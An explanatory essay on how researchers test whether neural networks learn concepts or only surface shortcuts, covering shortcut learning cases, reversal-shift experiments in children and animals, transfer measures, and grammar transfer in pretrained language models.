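# Testing whether neural networks learn concepts or only surface patterns

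## What separates a concept from a surface pattern?

A neural network can give the right answer for more than one reason. A network that identifies cows in photographs may have learned what cows look like, or it may have learned to detect the grass they usually stand on. Either kind of network would score about the same on ordinary photographs, and the difference would show only on unusual ones, such as a photograph of a cow on a beach. Machine learning researchers, drawing heavily on psychology and philosophy, have built tests to distinguish such cases.

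For these tests, a *concept* is whatever lets a system treat things as instances of one kind, or as cases of one rule, across new examples and new tasks. A system can have a concept to a degree. A *surface pattern* is a regularity tied to the particular words, pixels, positions or formats of the training task. The grass in pictures of cows is a surface pattern. Because most cows do stand on grass, a network can rely on it to recognize cows for a long time before anyone notices.

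### Networks and training

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum, and passes the output to the next layer. The weights determine what the network computes. Training usually starts with random weights, compares the network's outputs with the desired ones, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. Even a shallow network of such units can approximate any continuous function (Freiesleben, 2023, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*), so the form of the network rules out very little. The examples and the way training searches among the weights determine which function the network ends up computing.

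Developers often train a model in stages. In pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the model learns patterns from a very large body of data. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on smaller, more carefully chosen material. For example, a hospital team might take a network pretrained on everyday photographs and fine-tune it on X-rays. Anything the model learns in pretraining, good or bad, can then show up in every later use. A language model is a network trained on text to produce text, and a vision-language model also takes in images.

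### Red squares and blue circles

Suppose a network has to sort pictures into class A and class B, and every A in training is a red square and every B a blue circle. After training it makes no errors, but this doesn't show whether it relies on color, shape, or both.

Two colours and two shapes make four possible figures. The training data gives the answer for two of them and leaves the other two open, so 2² = 4 different rules about colour and shape fit the data perfectly.

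| Rule | Red square | Blue circle | Red circle | Blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A if red | A | B | A | B |
| A if square | A | B | B | A |
| A only if both red and square | A | B | B | B |
| A if either red or square | A | B | A | A |

A fifth candidate is memory. The network might in effect store its training pictures and give each new picture the label of the stored one whose pixels match it most closely.

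Researchers normally test a trained network on held-out examples, which are pictures from the same source that they set aside before training. Here those are more red squares and blue circles, and all four rules in the table score 100% on them. A network that memorises its training pictures and gives each new picture the label of its closest match also scores 100%. Held-out examples do catch a bare lookup table, which fails on any picture it has not stored. More held-out pictures would not help to tell the four rules apart. A single red circle separates the colour rule from the shape rule, and adding a blue square separates the two remaining rules from both.

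Memory is harder to detect. Suppose all the figures are centred, equally wide and equally bright on a black background. A red circle then differs from a stored red square only at the square's corners, but differs from a stored blue circle across the whole figure, so closest match answers A, as the colour rule does. Moving a red square into the corner of the picture would separate closest match from the colour rule. The square would no longer overlap with any stored figure, and its closest match would be the blue circle, because a circle covers fewer pixels than a square, while the colour rule would still answer A.

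Testing the network on a red circle is a small case of *distribution shift*, a difference in kind between the examples used for testing and those used for training. The test cannot fully identify the rule the network learned, because a network that answers B may be following shape or checking whether the picture is both red and square. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the general point that when the data fit many rules, a model can do well on shifted examples by accident. The training pictures also do not determine which of the four rules is correct, since that depends on the purpose people have in mind.

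In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on data in which several cues, such as colour, shape and size, each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on every combination of the cues. A cue's score is how often the network gives the answer that cue indicates, averaged over all the combinations. If every cue takes L values, a network that follows colour alone scores 1 on colour and 1/L on each other cue, because colour and the other cue indicate the same answer in only one combination out of L. With three classes, all three kinds of network scored close to 100% on colour, and two of the three scored 33.3% on the other cues, as expected if they followed colour alone. Repeating the training from ten random starts changed little. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks mostly relied on size.

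Researchers call this tendency to learn one kind of rule when the data fit many an *inductive bias*. Scimeca and colleagues attribute this one to simplicity, arguing that far more settings of the weights produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to find a simple one. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) had found the same ordering in *What shapes feature representations?*, where they trained a simple decoder to read colour, shape or texture from a network's internal activity. When two features predicted the label equally well, the network favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. Colour was also the easiest to decode from an untrained network, followed by shape and then texture. In some of their experiments, the network favoured an easy feature even over a harder one that predicted the label more reliably. These results all come from small classifiers trained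 from scratch on artificial data, and a large pretrained model may well have different biases.

Colour can also be a misleading cue in photographs of real objects. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) describes a network that seemed to tell oaks from maples by the seasonal colour of their leaves. When the researchers recoloured ten pictures, five of each tree, the network recognised the maple and became less confident about the oaks. Ten pictures is a small sample, but recolouring them changed the suspected cue without changing the tree, which adding more unedited photographs could not do.

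### What a concept lets a system do

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lists three main options: a mental representation, an ability, or an abstract object such as the meaning of a word. Most cognitive scientists treat concepts as mental representations. For instance, *A Unified Account of Concepts and Chunks* (2026) adopts a definition of a concept as a cognitive structure that denotes a set of things and characterises them by their regularities.

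We can test a network without settling most of this. Freiesleben leaves it open by asking what roles concepts play. One role is sorting. Someone who has the concept of a metro can tell fairly competently what is a metro and what isn't. The other role is functional, in that having a concept enables someone to do certain things. For example, a child has learned addition if she can solve moderately difficult sums she has never seen before. If she can add positive numbers but makes mistakes with negative ones, she has part of the concept.

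No single ability is enough for having a concept. Bulov (2023), in *Metaphysics of concepts*, imagines a person who chats fluently about tomtits, a kind of small bird, and mentions their black heads and yellow bands, but believes that they are mammals. Bulov argues that she lacks the concept because she cannot categorise the animal. In Bulov's theory, a concept is a set of abilities together with a further ability that coordinates them.

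Critics of the functional account, which holds that concepts simply are abilities, object that it does not explain the underlying mental processes and has trouble accounting for the fact that people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts. This matters for testing because two systems may produce the same behavior across the whole range of a test by quite different means, then behave differently just outside it. Bulov reserves the word "ability" for autonomous agents, which would mean an image classifier has only capacities, but the tests work the same under either word.

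*Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) lists thirteen conceptual abilities that recur across psychology, animal research and AI, and does not claim the list is final. Someone with the concept of a zebra can, for example, recognise a new one at the zoo, extend the word to an unfamiliar subspecies, build the idea out of *horse* and *stripes*, and infer that a given zebra eats plants. Tests of neural networks focus mainly on four of these abilities.

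Recognition is the least demanding test of a concept. The tester shows the system a new instance and checks whether it can say what kind of thing it is. Held-out examples test this, and a system can often pass by relying on a surface pattern.

Generalisation is a stricter requirement. The tester either keeps the kind of object or problem the same and changes its wording, symbols or appearance, or keeps the appearance and changes the one detail that matters. The tester then checks whether the network's answer follows the rule or the familiar form. The recoloured maple was a *surface-change test* of this sort.

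The test for combination comes from the generality constraint, an old requirement in philosophy that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls influential. Roughly, anyone who can think that the square is red and the circle is blue should also be able to think that the circle is red. A tester can train a network on some combinations of parts, then try it on new combinations of the same parts.

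The last kind of test is for reuse. If a network has a concept, learning one task should affect how it does on a second task that calls for the same concept. Researchers call this effect *transfer*. For example, in *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026) train programs to discover a secret rule for sorting coloured shapes into buckets, and ask whether learning one rule makes a related rule easier to learn. There is a further dispute about whether a system that passed all four kinds of test would understand anything.

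### Shortcut learning

Researchers call a surface pattern a *shortcut* when a network learns it in place of the rule that people intended. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) did much to popularize the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, where they argued that many seemingly separate failures of neural networks were one problem. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement but could only guess once the shapes moved, because it had learned to classify them by location.

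They defined a shortcut as a rule that fits the training data and works on held-out data from the same source, but fails on data from elsewhere, where the intended rule still works. This definition depends on someone having intended a particular rule, as they concede.

The idea of shortcut learning is much older than the name. Machine-learning researchers had already discussed "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect", named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from the people watching. Psychologists speak of unintended cue learning. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story, which one of them heard in person from a colleague, about rats that seemed to see colours in a maze but were smelling the paint. They also borrow a rule from animal psychology that researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the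 result.

One way to apply the rule is to remove whatever the intended solution needs and measure how much the score drops. *PragMatch* (2026) cites work in which vision-language models scored above chance on questions about diagrams without seeing the diagrams.

The best-known real example is a study of chest X-rays by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on new X-rays from both sources and from a third hospital group in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on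 new X-rays from those sources and 0.815 on those from Indiana.

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of the NIH scans. A network trained to identify the hospital from the X-ray alone was right more than 99.9% of the time for both. By the study's counts, if you pair every patient who has pneumonia with every patient who doesn't, about 73% of the pairs have the pneumonia patient from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. Ranking all Mount Sinai patients above all NIH patients orders every one of those pairs correctly, and it achieved an AUC of 0.861 without using the X-rays.

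The researchers then tested the explanation by training the network on sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospital systems. When both systems had the same pneumonia rate, the network did as well in Indiana as it did at those two systems. When the rates were 9% and 1%, its score at the two systems rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

This network appears to have learned something about both diseased lungs and hospitals, and its score on familiar sources reflected both. Within Mount Sinai alone, where recognising the hospital doesn't help, it still scored 0.805, although some of that may come from recognising the department, which the networks could also do. In Indiana it scored 0.815, which is far above guessing, though this rests on only 39 cases of pneumonia. Geirhos and colleagues describe the network as having learned little about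 pneumonia, which seems too harsh given these scores.

Newer networks still have this problem. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add a single disease to a real chest X-ray while keeping the patient's anatomy. Every publicly available model tested also changed its estimates for diseases that had not been added. Adding fluid in the lungs, for instance, shifted the prediction for hernia. Some of these shifts were correct, because the editing was imperfect. For most of the other conditions, radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 35 to 50% of the edited images. Training on both edited and real scans removed most of the effect, but the retrained network then tended to give too low an estimate for one disease when another was present.

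### Degrees of abstraction

"Surface" and "abstract" are two ends of a scale. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) trained a network on images that contained both a low-level pattern and a symbol. The network then scored 96% on the pattern alone and 33% on the symbol alone. The same kind of network trained only on symbols scored 100% on them, so it was capable of learning them. But a symbol is abstract only compared with the pattern. Likewise, the colour rule for red squares is a surface rule compared with shape, but fairly abstract compared with pixel matching, since it holds for red things of any size in any position.

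Freiesleben's example of a network that tells sweaters from shoes shows why no fixed line between concepts and surface patterns works for every purpose. The network might use the overall shape, which defines the class, or shoelaces, as people do. It might also use the fine texture of knitted wool, which people mostly ignore although it is a good guide to sweaters almost everywhere, or a background that happens to appear with sweaters in one collection of photographs. Anyone would call the background a surface pattern. The texture is harder to classify, because a shop can rely on it to sort photographs of its own stock, but a program that has to recognise a sweater in a pencil drawing cannot. A test of whether a network has learned a concept therefore always tests whether its rule is abstract enough for a particular purpose, which the tester has to specify.

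## How can a later task show what was learned in an earlier one?

Two networks can give identical answers on every possible input and still differ in how quickly they learn a new task. Transfer tests use this speed as evidence about what a network learned earlier, because a network that can reuse part of its earlier learning has less left to learn.

*Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm* (Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters, 2025) illustrates the idea with school algebra. A network that computes 2x + 2 might double its input and then add 2, or it might add 1 and then double the sum. Both procedures give the same output for every x, so comparing outputs can't distinguish them. The tester instead makes two copies of the trained network and trains one to compute 4x + 2 and the other 4x + 4. A network that doubles first needs only one change to compute 4x + 2, which is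 to quadruple instead of double, but two to compute 4x + 4, because it must also add 4 instead of 2. A network that adds first needs only one change to compute 4x + 4, which it can do as 4·(x + 1), but two to compute 4x + 2, which becomes 4·(x + 0.5). The copy that learns faster indicates which procedure the original network was closer to.

This assumes that fewer changes to the procedure mean less training, which isn't guaranteed, because training adjusts weights, not the steps of a procedure. Morrison and colleagues build on a 2014 result by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, who showed that even linear networks, whose units only multiply and add, can learn new functions at different speeds after computing the same one. The smallest case has two weights in a row and outputs w₁·w₂·x. Weights of 1 and 2 compute 2x, and so do weights of 0.5 and 4. Ordinary training changes the product w₁w₂ at a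 rate proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is 5 for the first network and 16.25 for the second. The second network therefore starts learning a new multiple of x about three times as fast, but this doesn't mean it has a better concept of doubling. Comparing one network on two later tasks, as in the algebra example, avoids much of this problem, because a network that learns everything quickly gains no advantage in that comparison.

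### Mazes and cups

Psychologists reasoned this way long before neural network researchers did. Morrison and colleagues trace the method to Edward Tolman's *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948). Tolman observed that rats that had wandered around a maze were faster at learning routes between points in it, and concluded that they had already learned a map of it. A rat that had learned only a fixed sequence of turns could have reused little of it on a new route. Historians of psychology still argue over what Tolman meant by a map. Delmore (2025) contends in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that reading the article as early cognitive psychology badly distorts it.

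A more exact version of the test came from experiments on *reversal shifts*, which Kendler and Kendler (1962), in *Vertical and Horizontal Processes in Problem Solving*, used to study how children and animals learn. In a simplified version, a child chooses between two cups, either a large black one and a small white one or a large white one and a small black one. At first the large cup always earns the reward. Once the child reliably chooses it, the experimenter changes the rule. In a reversal shift, the small cup earns the reward. In a nonreversal shift, brightness determines the reward instead of size, so that, for example, the black cup earns it whatever its size.

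| Cup | First rule: large | Reversal: small | Nonreversal: black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large black | Right | Wrong (changed) | Right |
| Large white | Right | Wrong (changed) | Wrong (changed) |
| Small black | Wrong | Right (changed) | Right (changed) |
| Small white | Wrong | Right (changed) | Wrong |

If the child has learned a separate link between each cup and its outcome, the nonreversal shift should be easier, because it changes only two of the four links while the reversal changes all four. The Kendlers put the same prediction in terms of habit strength. During the first task, choosing small never earned a reward, while choosing black did so half the time, so the habit of choosing black needs less strengthening.

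Now suppose the child has learned first to attend to size and then to choose the large cup. A reversal changes only the second step. A nonreversal shift requires the child to attend to brightness instead of size and to learn which brightness to choose, so this child should find the reversal easier. The two kinds of learner behave identically throughout the first task and differ only on the second.

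In *Some Experimental Parameters Affecting Mediation in Concept Learning*, Kenoyer (1967) used the same kind of counting to argue that the number of dimensions also matters. If the cups also varied in shape, there would be eight links. A reversal would change all eight, and a nonreversal shift would change four. A child who attends to size would still have only the second step to change.

Accidental rewards are a confound that favours the reversal. After a nonreversal shift, a child who keeps choosing the large cup is still rewarded half the time, when the large cup is black, and this reinforces the old habit. After a reversal, the old habit is never rewarded. The Kendlers therefore relied mainly on experiments that controlled for accidental rewards. In those experiments, college students still learned the reversal faster, while rats in a similar problem found the nonreversal shift easier.

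Children fell in between. Kindergarten children as a group took about equally long on both shifts, but slow and fast learners showed opposite patterns. Those who had been slow on the first task averaged 24.4 trials for a reversal and 9.0 for a nonreversal shift, while the fast learners averaged 6.0 and 15.5. In another experiment, children could solve the second task with either kind of shift, and the share who reversed rose from 37.5% at age three to 62.5% at age ten.

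Before a reversal, the Kendlers also had children of four and seven name the cup they were choosing. Saying "large" or "small" helped the four-year-olds but did little for the seven-year-olds, who presumably attended to size without help. Having to say "black" or "white" slowed the seven-year-olds so much that they did worse than the four-year-olds, though the difference between the age groups fell just short of statistical significance. Some children in these studies said the correct answer aloud while choosing the wrong cup, a few of them for many trials in a row.

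### Later objections

A fast reversal can come from practice at reversing. The Kendlers noted that rats given repeated reversals in a T-shaped maze eventually switched sides after a single error. Fish improved only slightly with practice, and isopods, a group of crustaceans, did not improve at all. People reverse quickly without practice, so the Kendlers still credited them with something the rats lacked.

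Total learning time is also a crude measure, because a nonreversal shift mixes two problems. Choosing the large black cup over the small white one is still rewarded, but the correct choice in the other pair has reversed. Tighe and Graf (1972), in *Subproblem analysis of discrimination shift learning in the pigeon*, scored the two pairs separately. A pigeon that has learned each pair on its own should keep choosing correctly on the unchanged pair, but one that has learned to attend to colour should start making mistakes there too, because unrewarded choices on the other pair weaken its attention to colour.

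In one experiment, 16 pigeons learned to peck one of two lit keys, which were red or green and either steady or flickering. When colour had been the relevant dimension, the birds made an average of 77.0 errors in learning a reversal and 35.5 in learning a nonreversal shift. When flicker had been relevant, the averages were 134.5 and 49.5. Of the eight birds given a nonreversal shift, five made no errors on the pair whose correct answer stayed the same. On the other pair, the eight birds' error rate was close to that of the birds learning a reversal. In effect, the pigeons had to relearn two problems after a reversal but only one after a nonreversal shift. Earlier experiments had found the same pattern in turtles and rats, whereas ten-year-old children made many errors on both pairs.

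In *Subproblem analysis of discrimination shift learning*, Medin (1973) showed that a gap between the pairs is still weak evidence. Let C be the probability that the learner attends to the old dimension, and c the probability of then choosing the value that used to be correct. Let F and f be the probabilities of attending to the new dimension and then choosing correctly. On all other trials the learner guesses. The chances of a right answer are then:

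- unchanged pair: Cc + Ff + (1 − C − F)/2
- changed pair: C(1 − c) + Ff + (1 − C − F)/2

The difference between them is C(2c − 1). Just after the shift, C and c are both close to 1, so a learner who attends to dimensions also scores nearly 100% on the unchanged pair and nearly 0% on the changed one. Medin simulated such learners and reproduced both four-year-olds' large gap and ten-year-olds' small gap just by making the simulated four-year-olds slower to give up a particular choice.

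The equations can still rule out attention in some cases. In one unpublished experiment, monkeys ended with 98% correct on the unchanged pair and 62% on the changed pair. Adding the two equations and subtracting 1 gives F(2f − 1) = 0.60, so the monkeys would have to be attending to the new dimension at least 60% of the time and to the old one at most 40%. Since C(2c − 1) is 0.36, c would have to be about 0.95. The monkeys' attention to the old dimension would therefore have fallen sharply while their preference within it barely changed, despite dozens of trials that should have weakened both. Medin's test rejected attention models for every group of animals examined but for no group of children.

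Medin also repeats a point made by the psychologist Mackintosh in 1965, that a slow reversal doesn't show that the learner ignored the dimension. Having learned to choose large can cancel the benefit of already attending to size. The same applies to networks, so a reversed task may show no overall transfer even when two strong, opposing effects are present.

Sirois and Shultz (1998), in *Neural Network Models of Discrimination Shifts*, conclude from the literature that preschool children learn both shifts equally fast, and that confounded experiments led to the belief that they find nonreversal shifts easier. With extra practice on the first task, most preschoolers learn a reversal faster than a nonreversal shift, as adults do. Sirois and Shultz reproduced both patterns in networks that connected inputs directly to outputs, with no units in between that could stand for "size" or "colour".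 Networks that trained until their outputs were within 0.01 of the target needed 6.48 passes through the data for a reversal and 10.08 for a nonreversal shift. Those that stopped within 0.4 of the target needed 4.25 and 4.28. A fast reversal may therefore reflect longer training, without any separate step of attending to a dimension.

Changing the stimuli when the task shifts makes the comparison cleaner. If the child has learned to choose squares over circles, the later task might reward diamonds over another new shape, or yellow over another new colour. The old links no longer apply to anything on display, so they cannot interfere much, and any advantage on the shape task comes from having learned that shape matters. Preschoolers do show this advantage, so they had apparently learned something about the dimension that the original design had hidden.

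### Measuring transfer

The simplest measure compares training times. In their game of hidden sorting rules, Mathew and colleagues use the *transfer ratio*:

T = M_transfer / M_baseline

Here M is the median number of moves, over repeated training runs, that a network makes before it starts a streak of ten correct moves in a row. M_baseline comes from networks that start the later rule with random weights, and M_transfer from networks that have already learned an earlier rule. Transfer is positive if M_transfer/M_baseline is below 1 and negative if it is above 1.

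In an invented example, five baseline runs need 1,800, 1,900, 2,000, 2,300 and 6,000 moves. The median is 2,000, which hardly depends on the 6,000-move run, whereas that run pulls the mean up to 2,800. Five runs that follow training on a related rule need 400, 450, 500, 700 and 900 moves, with a median of 500. So T = 500/2,000 = 0.25, and learning the related rule first cut the training needed for the later task by three quarters. If runs that follow an unrelated rule had a median of 3,000, T would be 1.5. T doesn't include the moves spent on the earlier task. If the related rule itself took 2,500 moves to learn, the network made 3,000 moves in all and would have finished sooner by skipping it, but T is still good evidence that something carried over.

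Mathew and colleagues trained five networks on each earlier rule and used each network for three later runs. They caution that the fifteen results share only five starting points, which makes them less independent than fifteen separate runs would be.

A second measure compares scores after a fixed amount of training. *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?* (An, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines Δ(A⇒B) as the score on task B after training on A and then B, minus the score after training on B alone. In another invented case, a network scores 75% with the earlier task and 30% without it, a gain of 45 points. The gain and the ratio can disagree. When B is easy, both networks may reach 99%, and the gain is zero even if one got there four times as fast. An and colleagues avoid this by including too few kinds of B example for the network to learn the rule from B alone.

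The first score on a new task, before any further training, measures something different from the speed of later learning. After a reversal, a network that had mastered a two-way choice gets everything wrong at first, whether it learned the dimension or the separate links, so only the speed of relearning can distinguish them. If the later task uses the old answers on new material, the first score is informative, because a network that has learned the rule can apply it at once. *On Neural Consolidation for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes the head start an earlier task gives, the rate of improvement afterwards, and the final level reached.

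Earlier training can speed up learning of a later task (positive transfer) but worsen final performance on it (negative transfer). *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse and continual learning* (2025) reports that for nearly every pair of its tasks, networks learned the second task faster after learning the first. But when a network learned certain memory tasks after tasks with few steps in common, its error sometimes fell quickly and then settled slightly higher than it would have without the earlier training. Researchers therefore need to choose between speed and final performance as the measure of transfer before they see the results.

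### Choosing the later task

A good later task is one on which a network that learned the concept should behave differently from one that learned only surface patterns. The table gives five common designs with invented examples. It assumes that the tester has changed or removed the first task's surface patterns wherever the design allows.

| Later task | Example | If the network learned the concept | If it learned surface links only |
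|---|---|---|---|
| Same classes, new labels | Label cats 0 and dogs 1, then give new photographs of them two new codes | Positive | Near zero |
| Regrouped classes | Separate cats and cars from dogs and lorries, then cats and lorries from dogs and cars | Positive, since whole classes change sides | Near zero, or negative if old pictures return |
| Same rule, new symbols | Reverse strings of letters, then strings of digits | Positive | Near zero |
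| Compound of learned rules | Learn a colour rule and an order rule, then a rule that requires both | Positive, and greatest after learning both parts | Near zero or negative |
| Reversed rule | Choose the large cup, then the small one | Less harm than from a nonreversal shift | More harm than from a nonreversal shift |

The first design fails if the new photographs contain the same surface pattern. If cats still appear on sofas and dogs on grass, a network that detects sofas also needs to learn only the two new codes, and it will show the same positive transfer as a network that recognises cats.

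A later task that regroups the same categories can show which of them a network learned to distinguish. Suppose the first task puts cats and cars in the same group. A network can succeed with separate detectors for cats and cars, or with a single detector that responds to either without distinguishing them. If a later task moves cars to the other group, only the network with separate detectors can reassign them as a unit.

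Mathew and colleagues vary how much of a compound rule a network has learned beforehand. Some networks learn rules A and B and then the compound A+B. Others learn A and an unrelated rule C before A+B, and others learn A and B before C+D, a compound of two different rules. If knowledge of the parts carries over, the benefit should shrink from the first sequence to the last. The networks learn partly by trying random moves, and try fewer as training goes on, so the researchers reset the rate of random moves before each new rule. Without the reset, a network that had merely stopped exploring might look as if its old concept were interfering.

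A single design can also test predictions about different amounts of transfer. *Transfer in a Connectionist Model of the Acquisition of Morphology* (1995) trained a network on one kind of word ending or prefix and then on another. It predicted the most help when the later task used the same process and the same forms, less when only the process was the same (such as new prefixes after old prefixes), and least when the process changed. A network that had memorised particular forms should benefit only in the first case. The second case therefore tests whether the network had learned something more general, such as that the change comes at the front of a word.

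### Controls

Freiesleben takes the everyday success of fine-tuning as evidence that networks do not learn only spurious features, since those would be useless on other tasks. This is right, but features can be useful on other tasks and still fall far short of the concept a tester has in mind. *On Neural Consolidation for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* moved layers between networks trained on different video games, and for Space Invaders only the first two layers helped, while the others did harm. It conjectures that low-level vision, such as edge detection, carried over. Comparison with the same network trained on the later task from random weights can show that the earlier training helped, but not which part of that training was responsible.

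A contrast task narrows down what a model learned from the earlier task. An and colleagues had language models translate sentences of one artificial language into another. The later task B followed the same grammar as task A with different words. The contrast task C used the same words as A but reversed the order in nearly every grammatical rule of the output language. Training on C gives a model the same vocabulary, similar sentences and the same amount of practice as training on A. As part of the design, An and colleagues stated that if the grammar carries over, training on A should help with B, and training on C should help much less or not at all. If C had helped as much as A, they would have had to attribute the gain to something the two tasks share, such as practice at translating.

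As another control, Mathew and colleagues continue training the network on a rule it has already learned, which should take hardly any time. With one of their two ways of presenting the board, this sometimes took longer than learning the rule from scratch. When that happens, a ratio above 1 on a different rule is poor evidence of a clash between concepts, because training on the same rule also produced a ratio above 1.

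In a variant, the network learns a different task in between. In *Phasor Agents* (2026), a network of oscillating units learns one mapping, then its reverse, then the first again. If it learns the first mapping faster the second time, it has retained something, even if all its answers had changed in the meantime. Psychologists call this faster relearning *savings*. Savings alone don't show whether the network retained a rule or separate links, since either would speed up relearning.

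The networks being compared also need equal exposure, because one that learns two tasks trains for longer than one that learns only the second. The experiments on overtrained preschoolers show how much extra training can matter. In the study of oscillating units, one of the six conditions used as much computation as the full treatment but omitted the replay of earlier patterns, the factor under study.

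*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) combined several of these controls to measure transfer layer by layer. The researchers randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into halves A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of network A into a new network, froze them so that further training could not change them, gave the remaining layers random weights, and trained those on B. If the new network did as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied layers were general enough to work for both halves. The researchers repeated this for every number of copied layers from one to seven.

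Copying layers can lower accuracy even when the task stays the same, because neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training and separating them breaks that fit. To measure this effect, Yosinski and colleagues also copied layers from network B, froze them and retrained the rest on B, so that any loss could not come from a change of task. Without this control, all the loss from moving layers from A to B would have looked like evidence that the features were specific to A. The first two layers moved from A to B almost without loss. Copying layers up to the third, fourth or fifth lowered accuracy mainly because of the broken fit. From the sixth layer on, the loss came mostly from features that were too specific to A.

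When the researchers let the copied layers keep learning, networks that started with layers from A did better on B than networks trained on B alone, by 1.6% on average. The networks with layers from A had trained for twice as long, but they also did better, by 1.4%, than networks that started with layers from B and trained for the same time. Longer training can therefore explain only a small part of the gain.

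## Does learning carry over when two tasks share only their structure?

Language models pretrained on large amounts of text can learn a grammar in one set of words and use it in another. An and colleagues showed this with T5 and GPT-2. Their tasks A and B both involve translating sentences into a bracketed notation, and they have the same grammar but different words. In task B, for example, "Emma liked that a girl saw" becomes LIKE ( EMMA ) CCOMP SEE ( GIRL ), with each verb in front of its subject and CCOMP where the English has "that". Task A uses words from a word list, such as "soke", "incurve" and "goladar", with "huave" in place of "that".

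The test sentences in task B went beyond the training sentences in two ways. Clauses were nested at most two deep in training but up to twelve deep in the test. Phrases such as "beside a bed" described only objects in training but described subjects in the test, as in "The baby on a tray in the house screamed". Task A included longer chains of clauses and phrases describing subjects, so a model that had learned A's grammar separately from its words could apply it to B's test sentences. The contrast task C reversed the output order, so the example above would become ( GIRL ) SEE CCOMP ( EMMA ) LIKE.

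The table gives the share of test sentences in task B that each model translated without any error.

| Model | Trained on B only | A, then B | C, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained | 18.7% | 71.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-2, pretrained | 8.0% | 47.9% | 8.1% |
| T5, random start | 4.7% | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| GPT-2, random start | 5.1% | 6.8% | 4.7% |

Task C didn't help the pretrained models, so the gain from task A must depend on the grammar. The gain was also incomplete, since T5 got 88.2% of the deeply nested sentences right but only 55.6% of those with described subjects.

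Without pretraining, almost nothing carried over. Networks with random starting weights got more than 98% of held-out sentences right in task A, then scored under 7% on task B. They had learned a way of translating that worked only for task A's words, and testing on the held-out sentences could not detect this because they used the same words. The artificial grammar imitates English, so pretraining may have already taught the models most of it, leaving them to learn from task A mainly how it maps onto the notation. Training T5 on about 3,400 sentences of task A gave it most of the benefit, and training on 200 times as many added only about five points.

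The models could also reuse part of a grammar. T5 lost less of the benefit when An and colleagues left the nouns out of A's output than when they changed how clauses fit together, but even with the changed clauses it did better on B than with no earlier task.

Another of their experiments kept the symbols and changed the format. The models learned to work out whether logical expressions were true, first with eight operators in a chain and then with eight operators in a branching structure. In the branching training data, one operator appeared only in some short examples, but every test expression contained it. Learning the chains first raised T5's score from 70.1% to 88.9% and GPT-2's from 64.7% to 76.3%. Guessing would give about 50%. When the symbols in the chains stood for different operations than in the branching expressions, the scores were 71.2% and 64.0%.

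### Does memorising come before abstraction?

An and colleagues saved a copy of T5 after every 1,000 steps of training on task A, then trained each copy on task B. T5's score on held-out sentences from A reached 90% of its eventual level about 48,000 steps before its score on B did. They call this pattern "memorize-then-abstract". "Memorize" is a little strong, because the held-out sentences were new to the model. At that stage, it had probably learned rules that worked only with A's words. A tester who had stopped training once the score on A levelled off would have found much less transfer.

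Language models don't always learn in this order. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) followed GPT-2 through its original pretraining and compared the words it predicted after different verbs. Verbs of giving and verbs of motion can both come before "to the", but different words tend to follow, such as "public" after a verb of giving and "airport" after a verb of motion. GPT-2's predictions began to differ between these two classes 50 training steps before they began to differ among verbs of the same class. With two other classes, both differences appeared at the same time. The model did not learn individual verbs first and group them later in either comparison.

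These results are compatible, since grouping very common verbs is much easier than keeping a grammar usable for words the model hasn't learned yet, and T5 had finished its pretraining before task A began. But the results mean that the delay An and colleagues found can't be a general law of how networks learn.

### How much of the surface has to stay the same?

Tasks A and B did share some surface features, including brackets and full stops. In the published examples, both also contain "the" and "a". Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) found in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* that small overlaps like these can matter a great deal.

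One study examined the rule that an English verb agrees with its subject. Most sentences also fit a simpler rule, that the verb agrees with the nearest noun. "Dogs on the donkey play the cello" fits only the subject rule, because "play" agrees with "dogs" although "donkey" is closer. The researchers trained small language models first on text that included sentences that fit only the subject rule, then on English text without any. Control models were trained for just as long but saw no such sentences in either stage. When both stages were in English, including these sentences in the first stage raised accuracy from 56.0% to 61.5% on pairs of sentences where guessing gives 50%. The gain was 1.7 percentage points when the first stage was in German and 0.5 when it was in Japanese.

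A language model handles text as a sequence of numbered *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Yamaguchi and colleagues next gave every token a new number in the second stage, so the model had to relearn English with the same grammar but an entirely unknown vocabulary. The gain fell from 5.5 points to 0.8, too little to distinguish from zero. When 1,000 tokens kept their old numbers, the gain was 5.8 points.

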